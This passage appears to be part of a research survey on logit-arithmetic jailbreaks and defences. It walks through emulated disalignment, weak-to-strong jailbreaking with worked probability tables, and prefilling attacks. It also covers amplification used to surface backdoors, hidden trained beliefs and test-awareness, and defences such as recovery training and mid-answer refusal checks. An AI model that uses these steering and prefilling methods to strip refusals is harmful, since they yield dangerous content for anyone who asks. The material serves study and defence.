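| Base model | Alone | With Vicuna (Llama-1 family) | With Llama-2-Chat | With Beaver (Alpaca family) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1 | 19.5% | 32.0% | 33.5% | 24.7% |
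| Llama-2 | 21.3% | 41.3% | 42.2% | 31.8% |
| Alpaca | 27.4% | 42.8% | 46.2% | 47.0% |

Llama-2-Chat was the best partner for Llama-1, ahead of Llama-1's own aligned version, and nearly the best for Alpaca. Llama-2-Chat was not trained from Llama-1, so the log ratio between them reflects differences in pre-training as well as safety training. The derivation explains where the formula came from, but the attack seems to need only a model that refuses reliably and uses the same tokens.

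### Whether stronger safety training gives more to reverse

Zhou's team argue that the more effort developers put into making a model safe, the more harm reversing its safety training can do. To test this, they trained models on a public dataset of preferences for helpful or harmless answers over worse ones. They made seven aligned versions of one base model, varying how strongly the training followed the preferences. They also trained seven models directly towards harm by reversing the preferences. A separate reward model scored the safety of all the answers.

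The claim held over most of the range. The safer the aligned model was, the more harmful the contrast's output became, with lower safety scores than training directly towards harm produced. At the strongest setting, however, the contrast was much less effective than direct training at producing harm. A larger $a$ made it less effective still, and the answers became too short to contain much harm. Zhou's team suspect that the token-by-token approximation fails at this setting.

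The formula suggests a more modest reading of the first result. Replacing the aligned model with its optimal form gives

$$\pi_a(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{-a\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The result depends only on the ratio $a/\beta$, so halving $\beta$, which makes the safety training stronger, has the same effect as doubling $a$. In theory, an attacker with a weakly aligned model could reach the same result by choosing a larger $a$, and stronger training only increases the effect of each unit of $a$. This also fits the breakdown at the strongest setting, where Zhou's team got better results from a small $a$.

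The experiment varied how strongly one fixed set of preferences influenced the model, but not how many kinds of harm the training covered or how well the preferences described them. Better coverage might give an attacker a more informative reward to reverse, since a log ratio can only penalise harms that training taught the model to avoid. The results neither confirm nor rule this out.

### What an attacker must already have

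The contrast requires full token probabilities from two models with a shared vocabulary, and it takes about twice the time and memory of ordinary sampling. Zhou's team left open whether the few top probabilities that some hosted services reveal would be enough.

The method is limited as an attack mainly because it requires the base model, which often complies with harmful requests anyway. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, note that anyone able to run such a contrast already has the less safe of the two models. Zhou's team likewise describe their work as using aligned models to make base models more harmful, which goes beyond bypassing a refusal.

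The attack is weak evidence that the base model's behaviour remains in the aligned model, because the attacker supplies the base model separately. Prefilling and resampling have to find harmful behaviour in the aligned model's own probabilities, while the contrast attack uses the aligned model only to steer the output away from what that model would produce.

### Using the contrast to find what training changed

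A developer checking a new model usually has exactly what the contrast requires, namely full access to the model before and after training. In 2025 the interpretability company Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* proposed sampling from

$$z_{\text{after}}+\alpha\,(z_{\text{after}}-z_{\text{before}}),$$

where $\alpha$ is positive. This moves along the same line as emulated disalignment but in the opposite direction, past the newly trained model, and exaggerates whatever the training added. The method later became known as logit diff amplification.

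In one test, researchers fine-tuned a small Llama model on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. Such data can make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects, but when this model was asked a question about a marriage, only about one answer in 10,000 was harmful. With amplification, the rate was one in 30, so a tester who sampled 100 answers would almost certainly have found a problem that they would almost certainly have missed otherwise.

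Another test, on a single mildly harmful request, used the method to predict the effect of a reinforcement learning stage before it had finished. A version of the open model OLMo 2 refused the request all 50,000 times before this stage and complied about once in 100 tries afterwards. When only 5% of the stage was complete, ordinary sampling still produced no compliance in 50,000 tries, but the amplified model complied once in 25. The logits had already shifted towards compliance, but too little to show in the ordinary samples.

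Goodfire also tested a model with a backdoor, trained to repeat a hostile phrase whenever a trigger word appeared. Without the trigger, the model produced the phrase in about one answer in 5,000. Amplification raised this to one in 50, and the tester didn't need to know the trigger. A better-hidden backdoor might leave no trace in ordinary conversations, and Goodfire calls for harder test cases.

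Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, a 2025 safety report, describes using the same method on a commercial system. Anthropic compared the model with its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, and with an earlier stage of its own training. In artificial scenarios that tempted the model to misbehave, remarks that it was probably being tested were more common in Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers than in the earlier models'. Amplification made these remarks even more common, and they often came earlier in the answer. It also made the model blunter, which Anthropic attributes to training against flattery.

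In some scenarios, the amplified model's output identified the scenario as a test and the ordinary model's did not. Anthropic take this as a sign that the ordinary model may represent the possibility without mentioning it. That is plausible, but the amplified model samples from a different distribution, and a small increase in the logits of test-related words is enough to explain the result. Amplification can point to a tendency worth investigating, but it cannot show how often the unamplified model acts on it.

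### From finding a rare failure to estimating its rate

Amplification overstates how common a behaviour is, but by an amount that may be predictable. In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri (2026) blended Qwen 3 4B with a version whose refusals had been removed. They measured how often the blends complied with a harmful request, starting near the unsafe version and moving towards the original. Once the compliance rate was below 50%, its logarithm fell roughly linearly, so they extrapolated to estimate the original model's rate.

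They tested this on requests that the original model had refused 100 times out of 100, trying to pick out those it would answer at least once in 100,000 tries. The line did this as accurately as ordinary sampling that used up to 30 times as many answers. The straight line is an observation and does not follow from the formula. The formula makes the log-odds between two tokens change linearly, but it does not do the same for the rate of a behaviour that can appear in many different answers.

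A reader's reply to the post gives a simple case where the method would fail. In this example, a model insults users with one word once in 100,000 answers and with another once in a million. If the unsafe version uses only the second word, blending in more of that version makes only that word more common. Tracing the line back then gives an estimated rate of one in a million, which misses most of the insults.

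Reichherzer and colleagues reduced the cost further by taking all their human or automatic labels at a single point on the line. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to write more secure code and used values of $a$ above 0 to make the insecure versions common again. For each failure they sampled, they calculated from the token probabilities how quickly that exact text became more likely as $a$ increased. The average over the failures gives the slope $s$ of the log failure rate, and hence an estimate for any other point $b$:

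$$P(b)\approx P(a)\,e^{(b-a)s}.$$

Suppose 12% of answers fail at $a=4$ and each unit increase in $a$ multiplies the failure rate by six. The estimated failure rate is then $0.12/6^4$, or about one in 11,000, for the base model and about one in 65,000 for the fine-tuned model. Confirming such rates by ordinary sampling would take hundreds of thousands of answers.

With 1,024 labelled answers for each estimate, plus some unlabelled ones to choose $a$, 37 of 41 estimates were within a factor of three of rates measured directly. The failures were as rare as about one in 10,000 to 100,000. The largest errors came when the model wrote whole functions, which can be insecure in several ways. One estimate was about an eighth of the measured rate and another was five times as high. All the tests used one model and fairly short pieces of code, so it is unknown whether the method works for long conversations.

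### Reading the differences without sampling

Amplified sampling reveals a change from fine-tuning only if the change is strong enough to affect which tokens the model picks, and increasing the contrast eventually produces nonsense. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) avoids these problems by not generating text. It feeds ordinary web pages to the model before and after fine-tuning, lists the tokens whose logits rose most at each position, and counts which tokens are listed most often. For example, a model fine-tuned on documents about baking cakes raises the logit of "cake" even in text that isn't about food.

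The hardest test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer and then trained to hide them. One belief was that recipes score better if they contain chocolate. The most frequent tokens included "chocolate", "Kotlin" (a programming language mentioned in another belief) and the names of several chemical elements. Kocher and colleagues linked tokens to at least a third of the 52 beliefs. Spanish web pages revealed another belief, about colour words in Spanish answers.

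The researchers already had the list of beliefs when they made these links. "Chocolate" would be a useful clue for an auditor without the list, but "math" and "population", which the researchers also counted, would be of very little help. In separate tests with simpler fine-tunes, an AI agent with access to the tokens was better than an agent without them at working out what a model had been trained on. The method shows which subjects the training affected, but an auditor must still question the model to find out what it learned about them.

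Auditors do not always have the earlier model. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) reports that amplified contrasts also work when the reference is a model with a safety prompt, which resembles the base-only contrast of Zhou's team. *BLOOM-WILT* (Skapars and Manino, 2026) needs only the model under test. It mixes the model's probabilities with and without a prompt asking for the target behaviour, and it found more of that behaviour than an existing automatic auditor in 30 of 32 model-behaviour pairs.

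The first of these studies used *AuditBench* (2026), a collection of 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. *AuditBench* warns that each model was trained narrowly to instil one behaviour, and that tools which succeed on one type of training often fail on another. Ordinary safety training changes refusals, tone, format and knowledge of the assistant's role all at once, so an unintended change will be harder to find in the difference between a real base model and its aligned version.

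## Steering a large aligned model with two small ones

In weak-to-strong jailbreaking, the attacker runs a large aligned model and uses two small models, one safe and one unsafe, to steer it away from refusing. Unlike emulated disalignment, this doesn't require a base model as large as the aligned one. Zhao and colleagues released the method in 2024 and presented it at ICML in 2025. They found that two 7-billion-parameter models could steer a model ten times the size of either.

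### Origins in detoxification and cheap fine-tuning

The arithmetic comes from research on making text less toxic. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, trained one small model on non-toxic online comments, which they called the expert, and another on toxic comments, the anti-expert. They then added the difference between the two models' logits to those of a third model:

$$z_{\text{steered}}=z+\alpha\,(z^{+}-z^{-}),$$

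where $z^{+}$ comes from the expert, $z^{-}$ from the anti-expert, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. A token gains probability if the expert rates it as more likely than the anti-expert does.

They tested this on 10,000 harmless prompts with GPT-2 Large. The chance that at least one of 25 continuations was toxic fell from 52% to 13%, and to 12% with the smallest pair of guides. The method also worked on GPT-3 Ada, a hosted model, although its provider revealed only the 100 highest log-probabilities at each step.

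When Liu, Sap and colleagues subtracted the toxic model without adding the non-toxic one, which gives the same formula as emulated disalignment, toxicity fell less and the text was less fluent than when they used both models. A model trained on toxic comments also learns the general style of online comments. The non-toxic model learns it too, so subtracting one from the other largely cancels that style. The researchers warned that people could also use the method to generate hateful text.

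Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, used the formula to avoid fine-tuning a large model. They steered the base version of Llama-2-70B with the difference between Llama-2-7B-Chat and its base version. The share of toxic answers on one benchmark fell from 67.4% to zero. Across five measures, the steered model closed an average of 88% of the gap between the 70B base model and its chat version. It solved 32.0% of a set of arithmetic problems, compared with 9.6% for the 70B base model, 23.0% for the 7B chat model and 51.8% for the 70B chat model.

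The steered model therefore outperformed both the large base model and the small chat model. Mitchell and colleagues used the same arithmetic in emulated fine-tuning and found that enlarging the base model mainly made answers more factual, while enlarging the fine-tuned pair mainly made them more helpful. If this division also holds for harmful requests, compliance could come from a small model and knowledge from a large one.

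### Two steps of an attack

Written with probabilities instead of logits, the formula used by Zhao and colleagues is

$$\tilde\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{large}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{unsafe}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{safe}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\right)^{\alpha},$$

where $Z$ is again the rescaling factor. All three models read the same request and the same answer so far, and they must share a vocabulary. The table works through the first token of an answer with $\alpha=1$.

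| | Refuse | Comply | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large aligned model | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Small safe model | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Small unsafe model | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Unsafe divided by safe | 0.111 | 16 | 2 |
| Large model times ratio | 0.106 | 0.64 | 0.02 |
| Rescaled | 0.138 | 0.836 | 0.026 |

The large model's odds were about 24 to 1 in favour of refusing. The small pair shifts the odds by a factor of 144, to about 6 to 1 in favour of complying. With $\alpha=2$, the probability of complying would be 99.5%. If the large model's odds had been 10,000 to 1 in favour of refusing, the same pair at $\alpha=1$ would only have reduced them to about 70 to 1.

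Later in the answer, the small models may agree. Suppose the next word is a technical term, and the large model gives three candidates probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. The safe small model gives them 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, and the unsafe one 0.42, 0.34 and 0.24. The unsafe-to-safe ratios are 1.05, 0.97 and 0.96. Multiplying the large model's probabilities by these ratios and renormalising gives 0.717, 0.189 and 0.094. The large model's preference for the first term is almost unchanged because the small models' shared uncertainty cancels in the ratio.

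### How quickly the small models agree

To test this in practice, Zhao and colleagues compared Llama-2-7B-Chat with a version of it whose refusals had been removed. They gave both models the unsafe version's answers up to each position and measured the KL divergence between their next-token distributions. Averaged over 500 questions, the divergence was highest at the start and fell as the answers went on. The models shared about half of their ten most likely tokens at the beginning and more than 60% later.

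This comparison isolates safety better than one between a base model and its aligned version, because both models had already learned to act as assistants. Many of the unsafe model's likely tokens were also likely under the safe one. This overlap helps explain why the attack works, since multiplying by a ratio can make a token more likely only if the large model already gives it some probability.

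However, an overlap of 60% still leaves four of the ten tokens different, so the measurements do not show that the large model writes the rest of the answer without help from the small models. A direct test would be to switch off the small models after the first few tokens and check whether the answer stays harmful.

Llama-2-13B-Chat diverged from the unsafe 7B model more than Llama-2-7B-Chat did. Zhao's team take this as a sign that stronger models resist harmful requests better, but it may simply be because the unsafe model was made from the 7B version.

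### Results on five large models

The main experiments used the 520 requests in AdvBench and the 100 in MaliciousInstruct. The small models had 7 billion parameters, and an attack counted as successful if the answer contained none of the refusal phrases on a list.

| Target model | AdvBench, no attack | AdvBench, attacked | MaliciousInstruct, no attack | MaliciousInstruct, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
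| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 1.3% | 99.4% | 1% | 99% |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 0.2% | 99.2% | 0% | 100% |
| Vicuna-13B | 85.0% | 100% | 89% | 100% |
| Baichuan2-13B | 67.7% | 99.2% | 82% | 100% |
| InternLM-20B | 92.1% | 100% | 97% | 100% |

The attack's success rate was at least 99% on every target, but by this measure three of the five already complied with most requests without the attack. So the evidence that it defeats safety training comes mainly from the two Llama-2 models. In a later test on Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the success rate was above 95% on MaliciousInstruct.

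The requests in both sets are old and blunt, so Zhao and colleagues added two broader benchmarks with 330 and 450 requests. Llama-2-13B-Chat complied with 13–14% of these without the attack and 96–97% with it. Unlike the search over decoding settings, the attack also worked when the Llama-2 models had a system prompt, with success rates of 96.5–100%.

The phrase list can overstate success, so Zhao's team checked it by having people rate 100 answers from the attacked 13B model. They report that these ratings agreed with the list every time. But nearly all the answers were successes according to the list, so this was a weak test of how well it identifies failures. The team also kept the higher of two people's ratings for each answer. The human ratings correlated only moderately with GPT-4's harm ratings, at 0.47.

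### Whether the large model made the answers more harmful

GPT-4 rated a random 30% of the answers from 1 to 5 for how fully they carried out the harmful request. The table compares the attack with two other methods on AdvBench and includes a version of the attack that uses an ordinary base model as the unsafe guide.

| Method | 13B success | 13B rating | 70B success | 70B rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
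| Optimised prompt | 25.4% | 2.59 | 56.2% | 3.15 |
| Best temperature | 94.0% | 2.43 | 80.3% | 1.75 |
| Small pair, base model as guide | 39.8% | 3.44 | 35.7% | 3.36 |
| Small pair, unsafe guide | 99.4% | 3.84 | 99.2% | 4.07 |

Answers at the best temperature were much less harmful than those from the small pair. Some of the paper's other comparisons are unreliable. For three prompt-based attacks on the 70B model, it reports average GPT-4 ratings of 0.3–0.5, although the lowest possible rating was 1.

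The small unsafe model complied with 96.5% of AdvBench requests by itself, with an average rating of 3.47. The attacked large models therefore gave more harmful answers than the model that steered them. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the attack draws on the large model's own knowledge.

Part of the increase probably comes from running the large models with $\alpha$ above 1, which exaggerates the difference between the small models. The small unsafe model ran without this boost. Going from 13 to 70 billion parameters with the boost unchanged raised the rating by only 0.23 on AdvBench and 0.13 on MaliciousInstruct. The rating measured compliance and detail, and nobody checked whether the larger models' answers were more accurate.

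Zhao's team also compared the wording of the answers to show that the large models were not copying the small one. The answers shared few phrases but were close in meaning, with a similarity of 0.79–0.87 on a scale where 1 is identical. This rules out word-for-word copying, but it doesn't show whether the large model added information, since two answers can give the same facts in different words.

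### A base model as the unsafe guide

For the question of what safety training leaves behind, the most relevant result is the one with an ordinary base model as the unsafe guide. Suppose that the guides were the base and aligned versions of the large model itself. With $\alpha=1$, the aligned probabilities would cancel:

$$\pi_{\text{large aligned}}\times\frac{\pi_{\text{large base}}}{\pi_{\text{large aligned}}}=\pi_{\text{large base}}.$$

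Using the small base and aligned models instead gives an estimate of the large base model's probabilities. This estimate assumes that alignment changed the probabilities by the same factors at both sizes.

With this guide, Zhao and colleagues reached success rates of 35–40% on the two Llama-2 models. They describe this as high, and it is far above the 0–1.3% without an attack, but it is less than half the rate with the specially made unsafe guide. It also appears to be lower than the large base model's own rate. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) found in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* that the base version of Llama-2-13B gave harmful answers to 80% of AdvBench requests. The two studies judged the answers differently, so the figures are not directly comparable.

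The shortfall may arise because the large model's training made it favour refusal more strongly than the small model's did, so the small models' ratio cannot fully reverse it. A base model also sometimes refuses, and that tendency could remain after the correction. The ratio removes some of the effect of instruction training, which can make answers less relevant. This would probably raise a score based on refusal phrases, so it cannot explain the low rate.

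The rates above 99% therefore depend on a guide that complies more readily than a base model does. They show that a small model's learned tendency to comply can transfer to a large aligned model, but not that the large model has returned to its base version's behaviour. When the attack worked with the base model as guide, the answers were still fairly harmful, which suggests that reversing alignment at a small scale recovers some of the large model's base behaviour.

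### Cost, easier attacks and the proposed defence

An attacker needs the large model's probabilities at every step. Anyone with that access usually has the model's weights too, and could fine-tune the model or prefill its answer instead. Zhao's team reply that fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model takes far more computing power than running it. Two 7B guides add about 20% to the computation for each answer. Guides with 1.3 billion parameters would add only 3.7%, though an attack using one of these succeeded 74% of the time on Llama-2-70B-Chat. These figures exclude the one-off computation needed to make the unsafe guide.

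The comparison with fine-tuning supports the paper's argument. On three 13B models, the steered model complied slightly more often than a directly fine-tuned one, and its answers scored as more harmful in five of six comparisons. Setting $\alpha$ above 1 may again explain this.

Zhao and colleagues' reply about prefilling is weaker. They point to earlier work in which forcing Llama-2 to begin with a word of agreement succeeded only 33% of the time, argue that writing a better opening for every request is difficult, and call their method an automated form of prefilling. But ordinary prefilling can be automated too, since another model wrote the openings in both the priming attacks and FAR.AI's tests. The closest baseline in Zhao's paper placed harmful words in the prompt, not at the start of the model's turn, so the paper does not show that steering is better than ordinary prefilling.

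The method is also hard to extend to hosted models. Zhao's team suggest that it could work wherever a provider reveals some token probabilities. When Liu, Han and colleagues tried the benign version on GPT-3.5, they could see only the top five token probabilities and could not make the model continue a partial answer, so they were limited to multiple-choice questions with single-token answers. Accuracy on questions about recent news rose from 54.2% to 56.5%.

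As a defence, Zhao's team trained Llama-2-13B-Chat to make 200 known harmful answers less likely. The paper's introduction reports that this training reduced attack success by 20%, but the detailed results show drops of 5–10% for weak-to-strong jailbreaking and 20–40% for attacks on the decoding settings. Under weak-to-strong jailbreaking, a model that had complied almost every time would therefore still comply with about nine requests in ten. The training lowered the model's accuracy on arithmetic problems by less than one percentage point.

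### Related evidence from newer models

Ratnakar and Vats (2026), in *The Geometry of Refusal*, applied similar arithmetic to Llama 3.1–3.3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, with each model filling all three roles. At each step, they ran the model on the request under neutral, permissive and restrictive system prompts, and added the difference between the permissive and restrictive logits to the neutral logits. They also forced the answer to begin with a word of agreement.

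On one benchmark, the attack succeeded on 95% of requests to Llama-3.1-8B and 90% of requests to Qwen-2.5-7B, and took about a second per request. The model families differed more on AdvBench, where the attack succeeded on over 96% of requests to the Llama models but only 68.5% of requests to the Qwen model, even at the strongest setting. Ratnakar and Vats attribute Qwen's resistance to its processing safety earlier in the network, but the small gap on the first benchmark makes this explanation less convincing.

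The steering signal comes from the target model itself, so the results do not replicate weak-to-strong jailbreaking. Some of the success seems to come from the forced opening, because Llama-3.3-70B gave harmful answers to 68.8% of AdvBench requests without any steering. Reversing the steering reduced this to 9.4%.

### Transferring safety to a larger model

The same transfer can make a large model safer. Chen and colleagues did this without running any small models during generation. They trained a single matrix on the 7B versions of Llama-2 to predict, from a base model's highest logits, how alignment would change the logits for the next token. The matrix reduced the 13B base model's rate of harmful answers on AdvBench from 80% to zero. It also reduced the rate from 96% to 8% in a chat model that further fine-tuning had made unsafe.

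A simple correction to the logits was therefore enough to make the model refuse direct requests. Other abilities transferred less completely. The 13B base model's arithmetic accuracy rose from 6.6% to 16.8%, about half that of the official chat version. The matrix was also trained partly on AdvBench requests, so the refusal result is weak evidence of how it would handle unfamiliar or disguised ones.

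Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) extended the idea to models with different vocabularies. Their method, AlignBeam, converts the safe model's likely tokens to text and then into the target model's tokens. It uses a weighted average of the two models' probabilities instead of a ratio, so each token's probability stays between the values the two models give it. After a few tokens, the target model continues alone, and a separate model chooses the safest of three answers.

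A 3-billion-parameter guide raised the average refusal rate of five models with 7–8 billion parameters from 38.1% to 91.5% on AdvBench. When Chawla and colleagues varied the number of guided tokens for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, guiding the first three was enough to reach a refusal rate of 92.7%. This is the test of switching off the guide, but with the guide steering towards refusal, and it supports the view that the opening of a response has a lasting influence. One exception was a model specialised in mathematics, which needed 20 guided tokens because with six it began with a refusal but then answered the harmful request.

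The guide's alignment accounted for only part of the gain, since an unaligned version also raised refusals substantially. The method barely helped with harmful requests disguised in longer prompts, where the average refusal rate rose by 1.5 percentage points to 21.0%. It also made the base version of Llama-3.1-8B refuse 26% of a set of harmless requests, up from 10%. Giving that model a fixed opening worked about as well: it refused 97.7% of AdvBench requests, compared with 94.4% under AlignBeam, and 29% of the harmless requests. As with the attack, fixing the first words may achieve most of the effect with less computation.

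Small guides can also make a larger model worse. *To Intervene or Not* (Gan, Li and Luo, 2026) tested a related method in which an aligned model supplies the next token whenever a base model is uncertain. Some pairs of models improved and others did badly, even with the same base model, and overlap between the models' likely tokens did not predict which pairs would work. On three of six benchmarks, pairs in which the guide intervened more often performed significantly worse. Limiting the guide to 15% of tokens did not solve the problem, because it removed good suggestions along with bad ones. Blending the two models' probabilities according to their confidence worked better, but the guide could still be confidently wrong.

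## Training models to recover after a harmful opening

Prefilling and repeated sampling work because an aligned model rarely switches to a refusal once it has begun a harmful answer. Qi and colleagues traced this to training data in which refusals always come at the start of the answer, and proposed adding examples in which they come later. In recovery training, the developer shows the model the start of a harmful answer and trains it to stop and refuse. Other defences detect signs of harm while the model writes, or change how it represents refusal internally. Nearly all of these defences work well against short harmful openings. They differ much more in how well they work when the attacker supplies hundreds of tokens, and in how many harmless requests they cause the model to refuse.

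### The training objective

Ordinary safety training can make a harmful answer rare just by making its opening rare. Recovery training is meant to also make the model unlikely to continue a harmful answer, however much of it the attacker has already written.

Each training example combines a harmful request $x$, a harmful answer $h$ and a refusal $r$. The developer cuts the harmful answer after $k$ tokens and trains the model to write the refusal from there:

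$$\min_\theta\;\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log\pi_\theta(r\mid x,h_{\le k})\big]+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x')\big].$$

The first term rewards the model for refusing after a partial harmful answer. The harmful tokens serve only as context, so the model doesn't learn to write them. The second term uses harmless instructions $x'$ with the answers $y'$ that the model gave before this training, to preserve its ordinary behaviour. Qi's team set $\alpha$ to 0.2. They set $k$ to zero in half of the safety examples, which gives an ordinary refusal, and to a random number from 1 to 100 in the other half.

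In the resulting texts, the instructions stop partway through and a refusal follows with no transition. Ordinary training data contains almost no such answers, so the researchers had to construct them.

They started from the finished Llama-2-7B-Chat, because its alignment pipeline is not public, and used 256 harmful examples. After training, the model's KL divergence from its base version was much higher over the later tokens of harmful answers. Attack success rates fell as follows.

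| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefilling, 10 tokens | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| Prefilling, 20 tokens | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| Prefilling, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised prompt, HEx-PHI | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Optimised prompt, AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Decoding settings, HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Decoding settings, MaliciousInstruct | 84.3% | 1.0% |

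After training, prefilling rarely succeeded at any of the four lengths tested, though all four were within the range used in training. The improvement probably comes from training on partial harmful answers rather than from extra practice at refusing, since Lyu and colleagues found that further training on ordinary refusals left a similar model vulnerable to prefilling. Optimised prompts still succeeded on almost one request in five. Unlike a few prefilled words, these prompts were chosen to work on this kind of model, and they may keep influencing the answer after its opening.

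The training appeared to reduce usefulness only slightly. On a benchmark that compares answers with those of an older OpenAI model, the model's win rate fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. However, the benchmark uses ordinary instructions, and extra safety training is most likely to harm responses to harmless requests that sound dangerous.

### Wrongly refused requests

Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, used recovery training as a baseline for their own defence and got less favourable results. They ran six kinds of prompt attack on five models and optimised three of the attacks directly against each defended model, which lets the attacker adapt. Recovery training reduced the average success rate across all attacks and models from about 28% to 11%.

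The table shows the results for one of the adaptive attacks, which searches for a string of tokens to add to the request. It also shows how often each model refused requests from XSTest, a set of harmless questions that resemble harmful ones.

| Model | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, recovery training | Harmless requests refused, undefended | Harmless requests refused, recovery training |
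|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 58.0% | 3.5% | 28% | 70% |
| Llama-3-8B | 17.5% | 8.5% | 2% | 74% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 59.5% | 8.0% | 2% | 60% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 40.0% | 23.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 46.0% | 43.0% | 6% | 2% |

The three models that gained the most protection also began to refuse most of the harmless requests. The other two kept answering harmless requests, but the attack still worked on them fairly often. Conversation quality scores fell for four of the five models, and Llama-3-8B's dropped from 6.4 to 3.8 out of 10.

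These refusal rates come from only 50 requests per model, and responses were classified as refusals by matching them against a list of phrases. Other researchers found a much smaller increase in refusals. In *J-Anchor*, recovery training raised refusals on XSTest from 7.6% to 10.0% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 6.0% to 9.2% for Qwen3.5-4B. The training objective leaves many choices open, including which harmless examples to use and how long to train, so over-refusal seems to depend on the implementation at least as much as on the objective itself.

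The defence is also less effective against repeated attempts. Coalson and Hong tried up to 7,200 randomly misspelt versions of each request. Recovery training reduced the share of requests that succeeded at least once from 98% to 58% for Llama-2-7B, and from 82% to 12% for Gemma-2-2B.

### Openings longer than those used in training

An attacker who can write the first 40 tokens of an answer can usually write the first 500, and *J-Anchor* includes a test with openings of that length. A version of Gemma 3 with its refusals removed wrote a long harmful answer to every request, and the researchers supplied the first 500 tokens of each answer to each target model. A classifier then judged only the text that the target model added.

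Recovery training cut the attack's success rate with a short fixed opening to 1% or less on both models tested. With a 500-token opening, the attack succeeded on 56–66% of requests to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, depending on the benchmark, compared with 88–90% without any defence. On Qwen3.5-4B it succeeded on 4–18%, compared with 83–92%. The longest partial answer in Qi's recipe has 100 tokens, far fewer than 500. The length of the training examples doesn't determine the outcome alone, since the two models differed so much, but nobody has explained why Qwen generalised to the longer opening and Llama mostly did not.

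In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) found a similar decline. They fine-tuned a GPT model to write harmful answers averaging more than 3,500 tokens and cut the answers off at different points. They then had each target model continue the text for 50 tokens and checked for a refusal phrase. After 500 harmful tokens, Gemma-2-9B refused at most 1.3% of the time without a defence and 47–61% of the time with recovery training. Claude Sonnet 4, a hosted model from 2025, refused less than 25% of the time after 100 harmful tokens.

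These figures can't be subtracted from 100 to give an attack success rate, because a model that wandered off the subject, or refused after the fiftieth token, would count as not refusing even though it did no harm. The trend with depth is still clear. Zhang's team describe recovery training as moving the point of failure further into the answer, which leaves developers having to train against longer and longer openings, since attackers can always write more.

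### Checking for harm while the model writes

Zhang and colleagues instead propose a method that relies on the chat template. During safety training, a model's refusals usually begin just after the special tokens that open the assistant's turn. They found that inserting those tokens again in the middle of a harmful answer often makes the model refuse, as if it were starting a new answer with the harmful text in its context.

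In the simpler version of Any-Depth Alignment, the system pauses at regular intervals and copies the conversation. It adds the opening marker to the copy and lets the model write up to 20 tokens. If those tokens contain a refusal, the system ends the answer with that refusal. Otherwise it discards the copy and the model continues its answer. This requires no training and raised Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate after 500 harmful tokens to over 95%, while the rate on Gemma-2-9B was 79–94%.

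The second version inserts the marker and passes the model's internal activations at that point to a linear classifier, which compares a weighted sum of them with a threshold, instead of waiting for the model to write a refusal. Zhang's team trained the classifier on about 30,000 harmful and harmless conversations, sampling them every 25 tokens up to the 500th. On new harmful answers, it gave refusal rates close to 100% for every open model tested, at depths of up to 2,500 tokens. The test prefixes came from other datasets and were up to five times as long as the training text, which makes this a harder test of depth than Qi's.

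Zhang and colleagues also conclude from the experiments that aligned models still represent harm deep in an answer but don't use that information when generating text normally. Classifiers that used activations at the inserted marker detected harm with more than 99.5% accuracy across several model families. Those that used the last ordinary token of the answer did clearly worse, and a line break worked less well than any part of the marker.

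A high classifier score does not by itself show that the model connects a harmful subject with refusing. After several hundred tokens of harmful instructions, any model that represents the text's subject would give a classifier something to find. The refusals produced by the simpler version are stronger evidence, because there the model makes the connection itself, without a classifier. On a DeepSeek model, the classifier caught nearly everything, while inserting the marker produced far fewer refusals.

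Over-refusal is harder to measure. On XSTest, Zhang's team report that the classifier version wrongly stopped 0.4% of answers from Gemma-2-9B and the simpler version 6.2%. The model refused 14.0% of these requests without any defence, so these figures must exclude its ordinary refusals, which users would also encounter. *J-Anchor* reports much higher total over-refusal rates for the classifier version on newer models, including 40.8% for Qwen3.5-4B when WildGuard, an automatic judge, assessed the answers. A second judge gave a rate of 4.8% for the same model.

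The researchers prepared their harmful prefixes in advance and did not optimise them to escape the classifier, so the near-perfect rates are weak evidence of how it would perform against an attacker who studies it. Each check takes about 25 milliseconds, however long the answer is. The model can still output a few harmful tokens between checks. Anyone running an open-weight model can switch the checks off, and Zhang and colleagues recommend the method for systems where the operator controls generation.

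### Restoring refusal inside the network

*J-Anchor* describes a way to correct the model's activations during generation, without pausing for a verdict. It uses the Jacobian lens, a published tool that estimates which words an internal state makes the model more likely to write later. The researchers used lists of words such as "sorry" and "illegal" to derive one set of activation directions for refusal and another for harm. They scored each set in standard deviations above its average on harmless text.

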